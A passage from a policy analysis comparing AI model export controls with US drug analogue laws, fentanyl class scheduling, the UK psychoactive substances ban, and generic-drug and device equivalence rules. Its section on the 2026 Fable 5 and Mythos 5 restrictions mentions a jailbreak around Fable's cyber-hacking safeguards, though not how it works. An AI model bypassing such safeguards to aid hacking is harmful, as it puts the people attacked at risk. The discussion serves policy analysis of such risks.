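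The rule did not control published weights at all, and it had a second exemption for closed models that open ones had overtaken. This exemption depended on a quantity that we can call N. To find it, officials would take the most capable published model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". They would then estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model using the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer than N operations would be exempt. The threshold in practice was therefore:

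T = the larger of 10^26 and N

As long as N was below 10^26, the exemption had no effect. If someone published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to reproduce, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26. Under the rule, N "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so better training methods would not lower the threshold. A developer could not lower it by withdrawing its model either, because copies of published weights remain in circulation.

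This design favours exporters. A company whose model used fewer than 10^26 training operations knows that it needs no licence, and a competitor's release can only remove restrictions.

A rival's release could therefore have immediately ended the licence requirement for a closed model. Suppose an American company has a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and needs a licence to store it in Brazil. A Chinese laboratory then publishes the weights of a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to reproduce. The American company no longer needs the licence, because the definition of "published" does not depend on who publishes. The Bureau argued that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a stronger one was available to everyone. The closed model might be as dangerous as before, but restricting it would no longer keep its capabilities from anyone.

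However, the text of the exemption does not quite match this argument. The Bureau says the exemption is for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", but the rule itself compares the number of operations, which is an imperfect measure of power because a company can use operations well or badly. The table assumes that N is 3 × 10^26.

| Closed model | Operations | Compared with the best open model | Licence needed under the text? | Licence needed under the explanation? |
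|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 × 10^26 | Weaker | No | No |
| Better methods, kept secret | 2 × 10^26 | Stronger | No | Yes |
| Wasteful training | 4 × 10^26 | Weaker | Yes | No |
| Ordinary training | 4 × 10^26 | Stronger | Yes | Yes |

The second row is the more serious problem. The Bureau itself observed that secret improvements in algorithms let closed-weight developers get more ability from the same computation, so the best American models were the most likely to benefit. Because N could not fall, the gap would also grow. At Epoch AI's estimated rates of algorithmic progress, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations a year later would be equivalent to one of about 4 × 10^26 to 10^27 at the earlier level of efficiency, but it would still be exempt.

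A real case shows how slowly the threshold might have moved. On 20 January 2025, a week after the rule took effect, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. R1 is a refined version of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule includes a formula for estimating training compute, 6 × parameters × data, which gives:

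6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek had also described its methods in detail, so N would have been around 3 × 10^24, about a thirtieth of 10^26. R1 was one of the best open models in the world, but it would not have moved the threshold because reproducing it would have taken so little computation. A closed model weaker than R1 could still have needed a licence if its developer had used 10^26 operations to train it. If DeepSeek had published the weights but kept an efficient method secret, N would have been higher, since outsiders would have needed more computation to match the result.

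#### Distillation and further training

The rule went further than the EU's in counting the computation behind synthetic data. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to count the operations that generated that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. A small model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, mostly on answers from a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26, would have counted as at least 2.05 × 10^26 and needed a licence.

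A developer could have gotten around this simply by taking 9% of its data from each of several closed models, or by publishing the data before using it.

The control did not cover a model made by further training an open-weight model unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of N, whichever was higher. Below that limit, a company could have kept the improved model private and still exported it freely. With N at 3 × 10^26, the limit would have been 7.5 × 10^25. The Bureau's explanation gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, which seems to be a mistake, since 2.5 × 10^25 is a quarter of 10^26.

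#### Who would have decided, and what became of the rule

An exporter could have relied on any guidance issued by the Bureau, or on any technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. If there were none, it could have asked the Bureau to classify the model. This would have kept each company from choosing its own benchmarks. But after a major open release, companies would have had to wait for officials to estimate N by guessing the compute needed for a training run that nobody had carried out.

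Harithas (2025) warned that the rule might encourage developers to publish their weights as an "escape hatch". Publishing would have removed the control from the developer's own model and perhaps from weaker closed ones too. Foreign militaries could have downloaded the published model, which would have defeated the rule's purpose. Few companies would avoid a licence by giving away a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But foreign developers, whose models the rule also covered if they were trained abroad on American-controlled chips, would have had a stronger incentive to publish. Many of them had less revenue from closed models to lose.

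None of this was ever tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) to formally repeal and replace the rule, and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (June 2026) still described the entry for model weights as "currently not enforced".

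### The letter of 12 June 2026

The next export control on an AI model contained no threshold. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against use for hacking. On 12 June, ten days after the White House's executive order on frontier models, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model.

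The letter "gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The cause was apparently a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives David Sacks's account of the government's case, which was that the flaw was serious enough to make a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

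On the day of the letter, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that the ability shown in the report was "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said that in its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws as Fable had. The report also contained code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it.

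On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Access to Fable returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The comparison may not have been the deciding reason for easing the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the 26 June letter, which refers to safeguards and to Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the government's decision to added safeguards.

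### Added capability or capability as such

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to decide when a model needs an export control. The first is to ask whether the model lets an adversary do materially more than the adversary already could. The second is to restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models have the same ability.

A control does little when an adversary can use another product. This argument weakened the supercomputer limits, and it supports counting only the capability that a model adds to what is already available. Counting only added capability also keeps controls rare, whereas a rule covering any capability that officials could call sensitive would apply to nearly every leading model.

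On the other side, Hoefer points out that a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread. If officials wait for proof that a model is new, they may act too late. To compare it with other models, they also need detailed, current knowledge of models around the world, which Hoefer doubts the agencies have. A test of the model alone is easier to administer.

The result depends on which other products count as available. GPT-5.5 is a closed model from an American company, so the Commerce Department could have restricted it with a second letter. The department could not have recalled Kimi K2.7 if its weights were already public. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart asked what governments could not control, and by that standard Kimi is much better evidence for Anthropic than GPT-5.5 is. If controllable products also counted, two American laboratories that released equally dangerous models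 in the same week could each cite the other's model, and the government could restrict neither.

American export regulations already have a procedure for drawing this distinction. To show "foreign availability", a company must prove that a comparable product is available from outside the United States in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The procedure is for ordinary national security controls and may not have applied to a letter like Lutnick's, but its criteria would suit AI models fairly well.

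Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report. The test is good evidence that those findings added little, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak as a whole, because someone might use the same technique to get results that weaker models could not match. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique hacking abilities, and that no tester had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of them.

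Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws "more effectively than any other model". The argument from added capability therefore supported lifting the control on Fable, as long as its safeguards held, but not lifting it on Mythos. It could even have justified restricting Mythos alone. The government instead let selected organisations use Mythos first, and kept the control on Fable for another four days. That order makes far more sense if officials cared mainly about who was using a model than if they were ranking models by what each one added.

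Anthropic is drafting a common standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The first proposed criterion is how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what "existing widely available tools", including weaker models, already allow. The others are the number of harmful tasks it works for, the effort needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. As other models improve, a jailbreak that scores high on the first criterion one year could score low the next, even if it still lets users do the same things.

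A sensible compromise would use both approaches in turn. The government could first impose a short control based on capability alone because, unlike a few weeks' delay, the spread of a dangerous ability is irreversible. It would then have to lift the control by a deadline unless it found through testing that the model added something to what adversaries could already get. The developer would have to supply the evidence of comparable products, since it has the staff to test them. Even a short control is disruptive, though. Anthropic lost its newest models for 18 days, starting three days after their release, and according to the company the ban affected a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

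### What other developers can learn from a named product

A letter naming two products is clear to the company that receives it. Anthropic did not have to count operations or run a benchmark to know that the letter covered Fable 5, and it could not avoid being covered by making the model score badly. The letter also took effect at once, while a new regulation can take months.

Everyone else learned very little from the letter, because the government did not specify in it which of several possible reasons it had acted on, and each calls for a different precaution. Suppose another company had a model that was as good at hacking as Fable 5. If the government acted because of the underlying model's ability, this company should have expected a letter too. If it acted because of the weakness in Fable's safeguards, the company might have been safe with better ones. If it acted because Anthropic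 refused to withdraw the model, the company needed only to cooperate. Hoefer also mentions a report, from a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. In that case, the company's security would have mattered most.

According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says it is unclear why only Anthropic's models were affected, and notes speculation that the reason was the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. If the government had published a comparison of Anthropic's models with similar ones, it would have been easier to tell whether the directive was a security measure or a punishment.

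In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (18 June 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had evaluated them all against one standard. They also asked what guidance developers could use to judge their own systems.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests a way to provide such guidance. The export regulations have a holding category for new technologies that are not yet on the main control list. Once the department identifies the features that concern it, it could publish them there as a technical description that applies to every developer. It would then have to commit to a measure and a threshold, and it could exempt abilities that uncontrolled models already provide.

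The letter's legal basis was also uncertain, which made its reach even harder to predict. It treated a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as an export, although the user never receives the weights. Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three opinions since 2009. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the new interpretation a considerable stretch, but acknowledges the department might argue that foreign laboratories can distil a model by querying it. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. If the courts rejected the interpretation, the government could still control the transfer of weights, as the Diffusion rule did, but not ordinary use from abroad.

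A list of model names also becomes outdated faster than a numerical threshold. The letter named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within five months Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Had the controls stayed in place, the company and the department would have had to argue over whether a retrained model with a new version number was still the same product. The department could have settled that with another letter, but Anthropic's competitors would have been no better able to predict when they might receive one.

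## Drug laws that cover substances similar to a listed one

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five lists called schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, includes heroin and LSD. Schedule II includes fentanyl, a very strong painkiller that doctors can prescribe. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, or Analogue Act, treats an unlisted substance as a schedule I drug if it is similar enough to a drug in schedule I or II.

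Congress wanted the law to cover similar substances because a chemist could slightly change a listed drug and sell the result legally until the government listed that too. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported in 1985 that this kept the police one step behind. Listing is still slow. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) normally needs an evaluation from the health department that covers eight factors, including the drug's pharmacology and its history of abuse. An emergency listing requires only three of them, but DEA officials quoted in *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), said it typically took over a year to list a new variant of fentanyl this way, and more variants appeared in the meantime.

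### How the parts of the definition fit together

The definition of an analogue has three parts:

1. its chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in schedule I or II;
2. its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug;
3. a particular person claims or intends that it has such an effect.

The substance must also be intended for human consumption, and the definition excludes listed drugs and approved medicines.

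The text has an "or" between the second and third parts and nothing between the first and second. Prosecutors argued that meeting any one part was enough. In *United States v. Forbes*, federal judge Babcock (1992) held that a substance must meet the first part and at least one of the others. An earlier House bill had the same three parts with an "and" after the first, but Congress dropped the word without explanation. The table applies both readings to substances sold for human consumption.

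| Substance | Similar structure | Similar effect | Seller claims the effect | If any one part is enough | On Babcock's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active variant of a listed drug | Yes | Yes | No | Analogue | Analogue |
| Inactive variant sold as a drug | Yes | No | Yes | Analogue | Analogue |
| Inactive variant sold without claims | Yes | No | No | Analogue | Not an analogue |
| Concentrated caffeine | No | Yes | No | Analogue | Not an analogue |
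| Powdered sugar sold as cocaine | No | No | Yes | Analogue | Not an analogue |

Other federal courts have adopted Babcock's reading, and the Supreme Court has assumed it to be correct without deciding the point.

### Four experts and one molecule

The substance in *Forbes* was alphaethyltryptamine (AET), which the drug company Upjohn briefly sold as an antidepressant in the early 1960s. Damon Forbes and his co-defendants allegedly bought it by mail from a chemical supplier that sold it openly and then distributed it themselves. The government charged them on the theory that AET was an analogue of DMT and DET, two schedule I hallucinogens.

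DEA chemist Frank Sapienza testified that AET was substantially similar in structure to DMT and DET. All three substances belong to the tryptamine family and have some hallucinogenic and stimulant activity. Another DEA chemist, Roger Ely, disagreed because their amine groups differ. The nitrogen in AET's amine group is attached to one carbon atom (a primary amine), while in DMT and DET it is attached to three (a tertiary amine). Two pharmacologists for the defence, James Ruth and Charles Duncan, also found no substantial similarity. They said that minor changes to DMT or DET could not produce AET, and Ruth testified that AET acts on the nervous system differently.

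These experts disagreed about which differences between the molecules matter, not about what the molecules look like. Sapienza accepted that reputable scientists did not agree on a method for deciding. At a trial in Southern California, a forensic chemist told the jury that two things are substantially similar if they are more than 50% identical. But the percentage depends on what one counts. AET and DMT contain the same atoms in the same numbers, so they are 100% identical if one counts atoms, although the atoms are arranged differently.

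Babcock dismissed the case because the definition was unconstitutionally vague as applied to AET. The defendants could not have known in advance whether AET was an analogue, since the government's own chemists couldn't agree. The law also allowed arbitrary enforcement. In 1990 federal prosecutors had declined to charge Forbes over AET because of Ely's opinion, and Forbes had obtained a copy of the DEA report that recorded this. Two years later the same office charged him for the same conduct.

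The ruling left the rest of the Analogue Act intact, and the government could easily fix the problem with AET by listing it by name. The DEA did so in 1993, using its emergency power to put AET in schedule I and citing its toxicity and its effects, which were like those of DMT, DET and MDMA. Prosecutors then no longer had to prove that AET was similar to a listed drug.

Most vagueness challenges have failed. In 2003 a federal appeals court, in an opinion by Chief Judge Wilkins, upheld a conviction for selling "Foxy", another tryptamine that prosecutors compared with DET. Foxy has a tertiary amine, so Ely's objection to AET would not have applied to it. Another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, rejected a challenge over GBL, a chemical that the body quickly converts into the drug GHB. The trial judge had reasoned that nobody would swallow GBL except to get the effects of GHB.

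Even when courts uphold the law, prosecutors have to prove similarity again in each case. Prosecutors told GAO that trials become a "battle of the experts" and that one jury may find a substance to be an analogue while another does not. The drug's effects are also uncertain, because researchers cannot ethically give an untested drug to people and have to extrapolate from other evidence.

### What the seller must know

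One of Babcock's reasons was that a defendant could be guilty without knowing that the substance resembled an illegal drug. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine and methamphetamine. Some of his labels said the product was not for human consumption, and others said it contained no listed drugs or their analogues. The trial judge told the jury it was enough that he knowingly distributed a substance with such effects and intended people to consume it.

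The Supreme Court held that the government must also prove that the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. It can do this by showing either that he knew the substance was illegal under the drug schedules or the Analogue Act, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the faulty jury instruction had affected the verdict.

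The Court also noted that requiring knowledge makes a law less vague. That helps someone who sells a powder without knowing what is in it, but it might not have helped Forbes much. He had reason to think AET was legal, so prosecutors would have had difficulty with the first route. Under the second, they could have argued that he knew the drug's structure and effects and was mistaken only about the law. Chief Justice Roberts thought that knowing a drug's identity should not be enough. He pointed out that dextromethorphan and hydrocodone are both cough suppressants that people also take recreationally, and that few readers would know that only hydrocodone is a controlled substance.

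In 2018 Congress made labels like McFadden's less useful to sellers. Under the U.S. Code's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues*, courts deciding whether a seller intended people to consume a substance may consider how it was marketed, whether it is useful for its advertised purpose, and how its price compares with that of the product it is sold as. Evidence that the substance was not marketed for human consumption is not enough by itself to show that the seller did not intend people to consume it.

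### Whether one analogue can be compared with another

Suppose a court finds that substance A is an analogue of heroin, and a chemist then makes substance B, which resembles A but not heroin. Under the text of the law, B is arguably an analogue too. An analogue must resemble "a controlled substance in schedule I or II", and the U.S. Code treats A as a schedule I substance "for the purposes of any Federal law", a phrase Congress introduced in 1988. The definition of an analogue is part of federal law, so A would count as a schedule I substance there too.

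The opposing argument is stronger. The definition of an analogue excludes controlled substances, so if A became a controlled substance for every purpose, it would no longer be an analogue. Courts also read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and Congress was concerned about variants of drugs it had listed. The question did not arise in *Forbes* or *McFadden* because prosecutors in both cases compared the substances with listed drugs.

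The law would reach much further if it allowed chains, in which substance B counts as an analogue because it resembles substance A, which is itself an analogue of a listed drug. If each new substance kept 80% of the previous one's features and lost a different part each time, the third would share only about 51% of the listed drug's features and the fifth about 33%. Sellers can check the published schedules, but no official list contains everything that a jury might consider an analogue, so B's seller would first have to predict whether a jury would consider A one.

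The government can still extend the chain one official step at a time by listing A, and B's maker can then look up the reference. Medical device regulators allow chains without such a step, since one cleared device can serve as the reference for the next.

### Defining the whole fentanyl family

By 2018 the DEA was struggling to keep up with new variants of fentanyl, some of them far stronger than fentanyl itself. On 6 February DEA (2018) temporarily placed a whole class of "fentanyl-related substances" in schedule I. The order covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of modification, unless the DEA has listed it separately. Roughly, they are:

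- replacing the ring at one end of the molecule with another single ring;
- adding certain groups to that end;
- adding certain groups to the central ring;
- replacing the ring attached to the nitrogen atom with another aromatic ring;
- replacing the propionyl group, a short chain attached to the same nitrogen, with another group of the same type (an acyl group).

Cyclobutyl fentanyl, for instance, differs from fentanyl only in its acyl group, so it belongs to the class. A chemist can establish this from the molecule's structure. The jury does not have to decide whether the difference is substantial, and the prosecutor does not have to prove any effect. The rule still compares substances with fentanyl, but it lists the differences a substance can have and still belong to the class, instead of leaving the margin undefined.

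Officials can name members of the class later. DEA's *Chemical names of previously controlled fentanyl related substances* (2019) identified five substances that the order already covered. Congress extended the temporary order several times, then made the class permanent in July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (HALT Fentanyl Act). Under the act, the Attorney General may publish a list of members, but a substance missing from the list can still be illegal. Sellers and researchers can therefore use the list to identify some illegal substances, but not to confirm that a substance is legal.

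The class includes thousands of substances, many of which nobody has made. The health department doubted that it could evaluate them all, so the DEA needed Congress to make the order permanent. Some of the substances may be harmless or even useful. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, shows that a drug can resemble dangerous opioids in structure but have the opposite effect. Civil rights groups told GAO that people could go to prison for harmless substances. The HALT Fentanyl Act makes research on schedule I drugs easier, but the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that the act has no fast procedure for removing a substance that turns out to pose little risk.

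Making the class permanent may also widen the reach of the Analogue Act. Every member of the class is now in schedule I, so a prosecutor could argue that a substance outside the five modifications is an analogue of one of the thousands of members, even one that nobody has named.

### Did makers move to other drugs?

Police forces reported 7,058 encounters with unlisted fentanyl variants in 2016 and 2017, and 787 in 2018 and 2019. Most of this 89% fall comes from a change in which variants counted as unlisted. The DEA had listed 11 common variants by name shortly before the order, and the later figure leaves out 5,065 reports of them. With those included, the fall is about 17%.

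The number of new variants is better evidence that the order discouraged invention. The DEA identified 26 new variants in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the 30 months after it, so the rate fell from about one a month to one every two and a half months. GAO did not try to determine the cause of the decline. China, a major source, banned fentanyl-related substances as a class in May 2019, and prices and police priorities may also have changed.

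Some makers may have switched to ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal. In 2018, deaths involving fentanyl rose while deaths involving its variants fell. The class rule had led to only eight prosecutions by December 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* counts 3,639 sentences for fentanyl trafficking in fiscal 2024, compared with 348 for all its analogues.

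Others seem to have moved to nitazenes, opioids with a different core structure, some of which are stronger than fentanyl. A Swiss company developed nitazenes in the 1950s but never brought them to market. The first to spread widely, isotonitazene, appeared in Europe and North America in 2019, a year after the American order. *Price of Nitazenes for Sale on Cryptomarkets and Surface Web Shops* reports that countries had notified the United Nations of 34 variants by February 2026.

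Researchers differ in how firmly they link restrictions on fentanyl to the emergence of nitazenes. *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* states that restrictions on fentanyl and its derivatives led to their emergence. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)*, an Australian study of deaths, reports only an association between the class-wide bans and the new opioids. *Old Drugs and New Challenges* says illicit chemists appear to have searched old research papers for other opioids as authorities listed more fentanyl variants.

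The class rule probably sped up a search for other opioid families that listing individual variants had already started. The timing and motive are consistent with the rule having contributed, but the search began before it. The UK banned U-47,700, an opioid unrelated to fentanyl, in June 2017, eight months before the American order.

Nitazenes fall outside the fentanyl class, but the older Analogue Act may well cover them. Etonitazene has been under international control since 1961 and is in schedule I. Isotonitazene differs from it by one small side group, so prosecutors had a good case under the Act before the DEA listed isotonitazene too. Makers who switched to nitazenes therefore avoided the fentanyl class rule, which is easy to apply, but not the vaguer Analogue Act.

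Congress could also ban the nitazenes as a class, but this would similarly hinder research. *A µ-opioid receptor superagonist analgesic with minimal adverse effects* describes a new nitazene that might treat pain and opioid addiction. A 2019 bill would instead have covered every drug that activates the mu opioid receptor, the main target of morphine and fentanyl. That definition would include fentanyls, nitazenes, and any future family that works the same way.

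### Britain's ban on psychoactive effects

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 goes further by covering substances whether or not they resemble a listed drug. It bans the production and supply, for human consumption, of any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Parliament had to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines from this broad definition. Drugs that the older Misuse of Drugs Act lists by name stay under that law, which has higher maximum penalties. Possessing an unlisted substance for personal use is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

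The table compares how the three designs treat four substances that someone sells for recreational use, assuming that no law lists them by name.

| Substance | Analogue Act | Fentanyl class | UK act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active fentanyl variant with one of the five modifications | If a jury finds it similar | Covered | Covered |
| Inactive variant with one of the five modifications | Only if the seller claims or intends an effect | Covered | Not covered |
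| New nitazene | If a jury finds it similar to a listed one | Not covered | Covered |
| Nitrous oxide | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The British definition has held up in court. Defendants argued that nitrous oxide was an exempt medicine and that it was not psychoactive, but the Court of Appeal rejected both arguments. Others disputed whether laboratory tests were enough to prove that synthetic cannabinoids are psychoactive, but the trial courts accepted the tests. Someone still has to test each new compound before a prosecution can succeed.

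The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that the open trade had largely ended. In the first six months, police forces reported that 31 specialist shops had closed and 332 retailers had stopped selling the substances. Use fell considerably among adults, especially those aged 16 to 24, but did not change significantly among children, and use in prisons stayed high or rose. Street dealers became the main source, and the drugs became more potent, although this was also happening elsewhere. Related deaths fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland.

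New substances also continued to appear, which the act was supposed to prevent, though the evidence comes from a small number of samples. The Home Office suggests two plausible reasons. Makers still benefit from keeping their drugs off the named list, which carries higher penalties, and they sell to other countries where a small chemical change may still make a drug legal.

The Home Office concluded in its review that the act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform, a group that campaigns for drug law reform, interpreted the same review as an admission of extensive failure in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018). The review's findings support the government's view on shop sales and adult use, and Transform's view on new substances and vulnerable users. Because the ban applied to the whole country at once, there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.

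### Lessons for comparing AI models

The disagreement in *Forbes* could easily recur with AI, since two evaluators who accept the same benchmark scores may still weigh programming and biology differently. More testing would not settle that, so the drafters have to decide which differences matter, as the DEA did when it specified the five modifications.

An AI rule could similarly name a dangerous model and cover the family of models that developers make from it by further training, distillation, pruning or quantization. New York's original RAISE Act did this for some distilled models. Developers would have a clear definition, but it would exclude a model that a rival trained independently to the same ability, just as the fentanyl class excludes nitazenes. A capability threshold would cover that model but, like the British act, would need exemptions for ordinary products and a test for each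 new model.

Some lessons from drug laws do not apply to AI models, because a molecule has a fixed structure. Different laboratories can confirm that they have the same substance, and its maker cannot make it behave differently during a test. Developers can change a model by retraining it, giving it new tools or removing its safeguards. A model's structure is also a poor guide to its abilities, since two models with the same design and number of parameters can differ greatly depending on their training.

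Courts also require less precise notice from laws with civil penalties, which include most AI laws, than from laws that can send people to prison, such as the Analogue Act. A comparison that was too vague for Forbes might therefore be acceptable for a large AI developer.

The biggest difference is that the reference for drugs is a public schedule, which changes only when officials or legislators act. Under a moving reference, the release of a better model frees weaker ones from regulation, but the arrival of a stronger drug leaves weaker drugs on the schedule. Heroin, for example, remained a reference after fentanyl reached the street. A government that wanted the same for AI could publish a list of models it had tested and found dangerous, and cover any model with similar or greater abilities of the same kind. The list would grow as testing continued, and a model would leave it only if officials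 decided the danger had passed.

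## Medicines and devices approved by comparison with an existing product

The maker of a generic medicine can rely on the original manufacturer's clinical trials, instead of running its own, if it shows that its product resembles the original. Resemblance therefore helps the maker, whereas under the Analogue Act a seller can go to prison because a substance resembles a listed drug. Makers of medical devices and developers of new treatments can also win approval by comparing their product with an existing one. These systems differ in which product they use as the reference, and that choice largely determines how much later products can come to differ from the original.

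### Generic drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) names the approved drug that a generic must match, usually the original brand. The generic must be bioequivalent to it, meaning that the same dose releases the active ingredient into the blood at about the same rate and in about the same amount. Generic makers file a shortened application called an ANDA, and FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) describes the recommended tests.

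In the usual design, healthy volunteers take the generic and the reference product in random order, with a long enough break for the first dose to leave the body. Researchers take 12 to 18 blood samples per dose and calculate the drug's highest concentration and the total exposure over time. For each measure, they divide the generic's average by the reference's and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the ratio, a range that allows for chance variation. The whole interval must lie between 80.00% and 125.00%. These limits are symmetrical as ratios, since 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8.

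Suppose 24 volunteers take part, and the same person's exposure to the drug varies by about 20% from one dose to the next. If the measured ratio is R, the interval is roughly:

R × e^(−0.098) to R × e^(0.098)

The table applies this to two hypothetical generics, and then to a larger study of the second.

| Generic | Volunteers | Measured ratio | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
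| A | 24 | 95% | 86.1% to 104.8% | Pass |
| B | 24 | 88% | 79.8% to 97.1% | Fail |
| B | 48 | 88% | 82.2% to 94.2% | Pass |

B's measured ratio is inside the limits both times, but the small study cannot rule out a true ratio below 80%. Uncertainty therefore counts against the applicant, which gives it a reason to run a good study. An applicant could also repeat a small study until it passed by chance, so the FDA requires companies to submit every study of the same formulation, including failed ones. Companies also cannot drop a volunteer's data just because it is a statistical outlier.

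The FDA adjusts the criteria for some drugs. If small differences in blood concentration could cause serious harm, it accounts for the reference drug's own variability and checks whether the generic varies more from dose to dose. It allows a different adjustment for drugs whose absorption varies widely within the same person.

Companies must compare every generic with the same original drug, so small differences do not build up. Suppose each new generic delivers 93% of the exposure of the product it is compared with. If companies could compare each generic with the previous one, exposure would fall to 86% of the original with the second generic and 80% with the third. When each is compared with the original, all of them stay at 93%. Two generics can still differ more from each other than from the original. One at 92% and another at 108% might both pass, and a patient who switched from the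 second to the first would get about 15% less of the drug.

If the original drug leaves the market, the FDA can name another product for companies to test against. If the replacement is a generic with 93% of the original's exposure, a new generic with 93% of the replacement's exposure would have 86% of the original's. This is a form of drift, but the agency chooses when it happens and publishes the new reference in its list of approved drugs, the Orange Book. Later applicants use the same replacement, so a single withdrawal adds only one link to the chain of comparisons.

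### Medical devices and their predicates

Most medical devices reach the American market under section 510(k) of the federal food and drug law. The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. When Congress created this system in 1976, the first predicates were devices already on sale, and nobody had systematically assessed them for safety and effectiveness. A 1990 law also permitted comparisons with devices marketed after 1976, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). A device the FDA cleared by comparison can therefore be the predicate for the next one.

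The law sets no numerical margin for "substantially equivalent". If a device has new technological features, the FDA can ask for evidence, including clinical studies, that it is as safe and effective as its predicate. In fiscal years 2005 to 2007, the agency found 99.5% of such devices equivalent. This figure covers only applications that the FDA decided, not any that companies withdrew.

*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, describes how devices change through repeated clearances. Each device may differ slightly from its predicate in its materials, its power source or the part of the body it treats.

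#### The ancestry of a metal hip

The best-known example is DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The FDA classed metal-on-metal hips as high-risk devices, which normally need full premarket approval based on clinical data. But Congress had temporarily let some types of high-risk device use 510(k) instead, and in December 2012 the exception still covered 19 types, including these hips.

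The FDA cleared the ASR XL on 2 July 2008. The record on Innolitics, a device database, shows that DePuy supplied no clinical data and relied on similarities in design and materials. The predicates included earlier DePuy cups and a metal hip system from Wright Medical.

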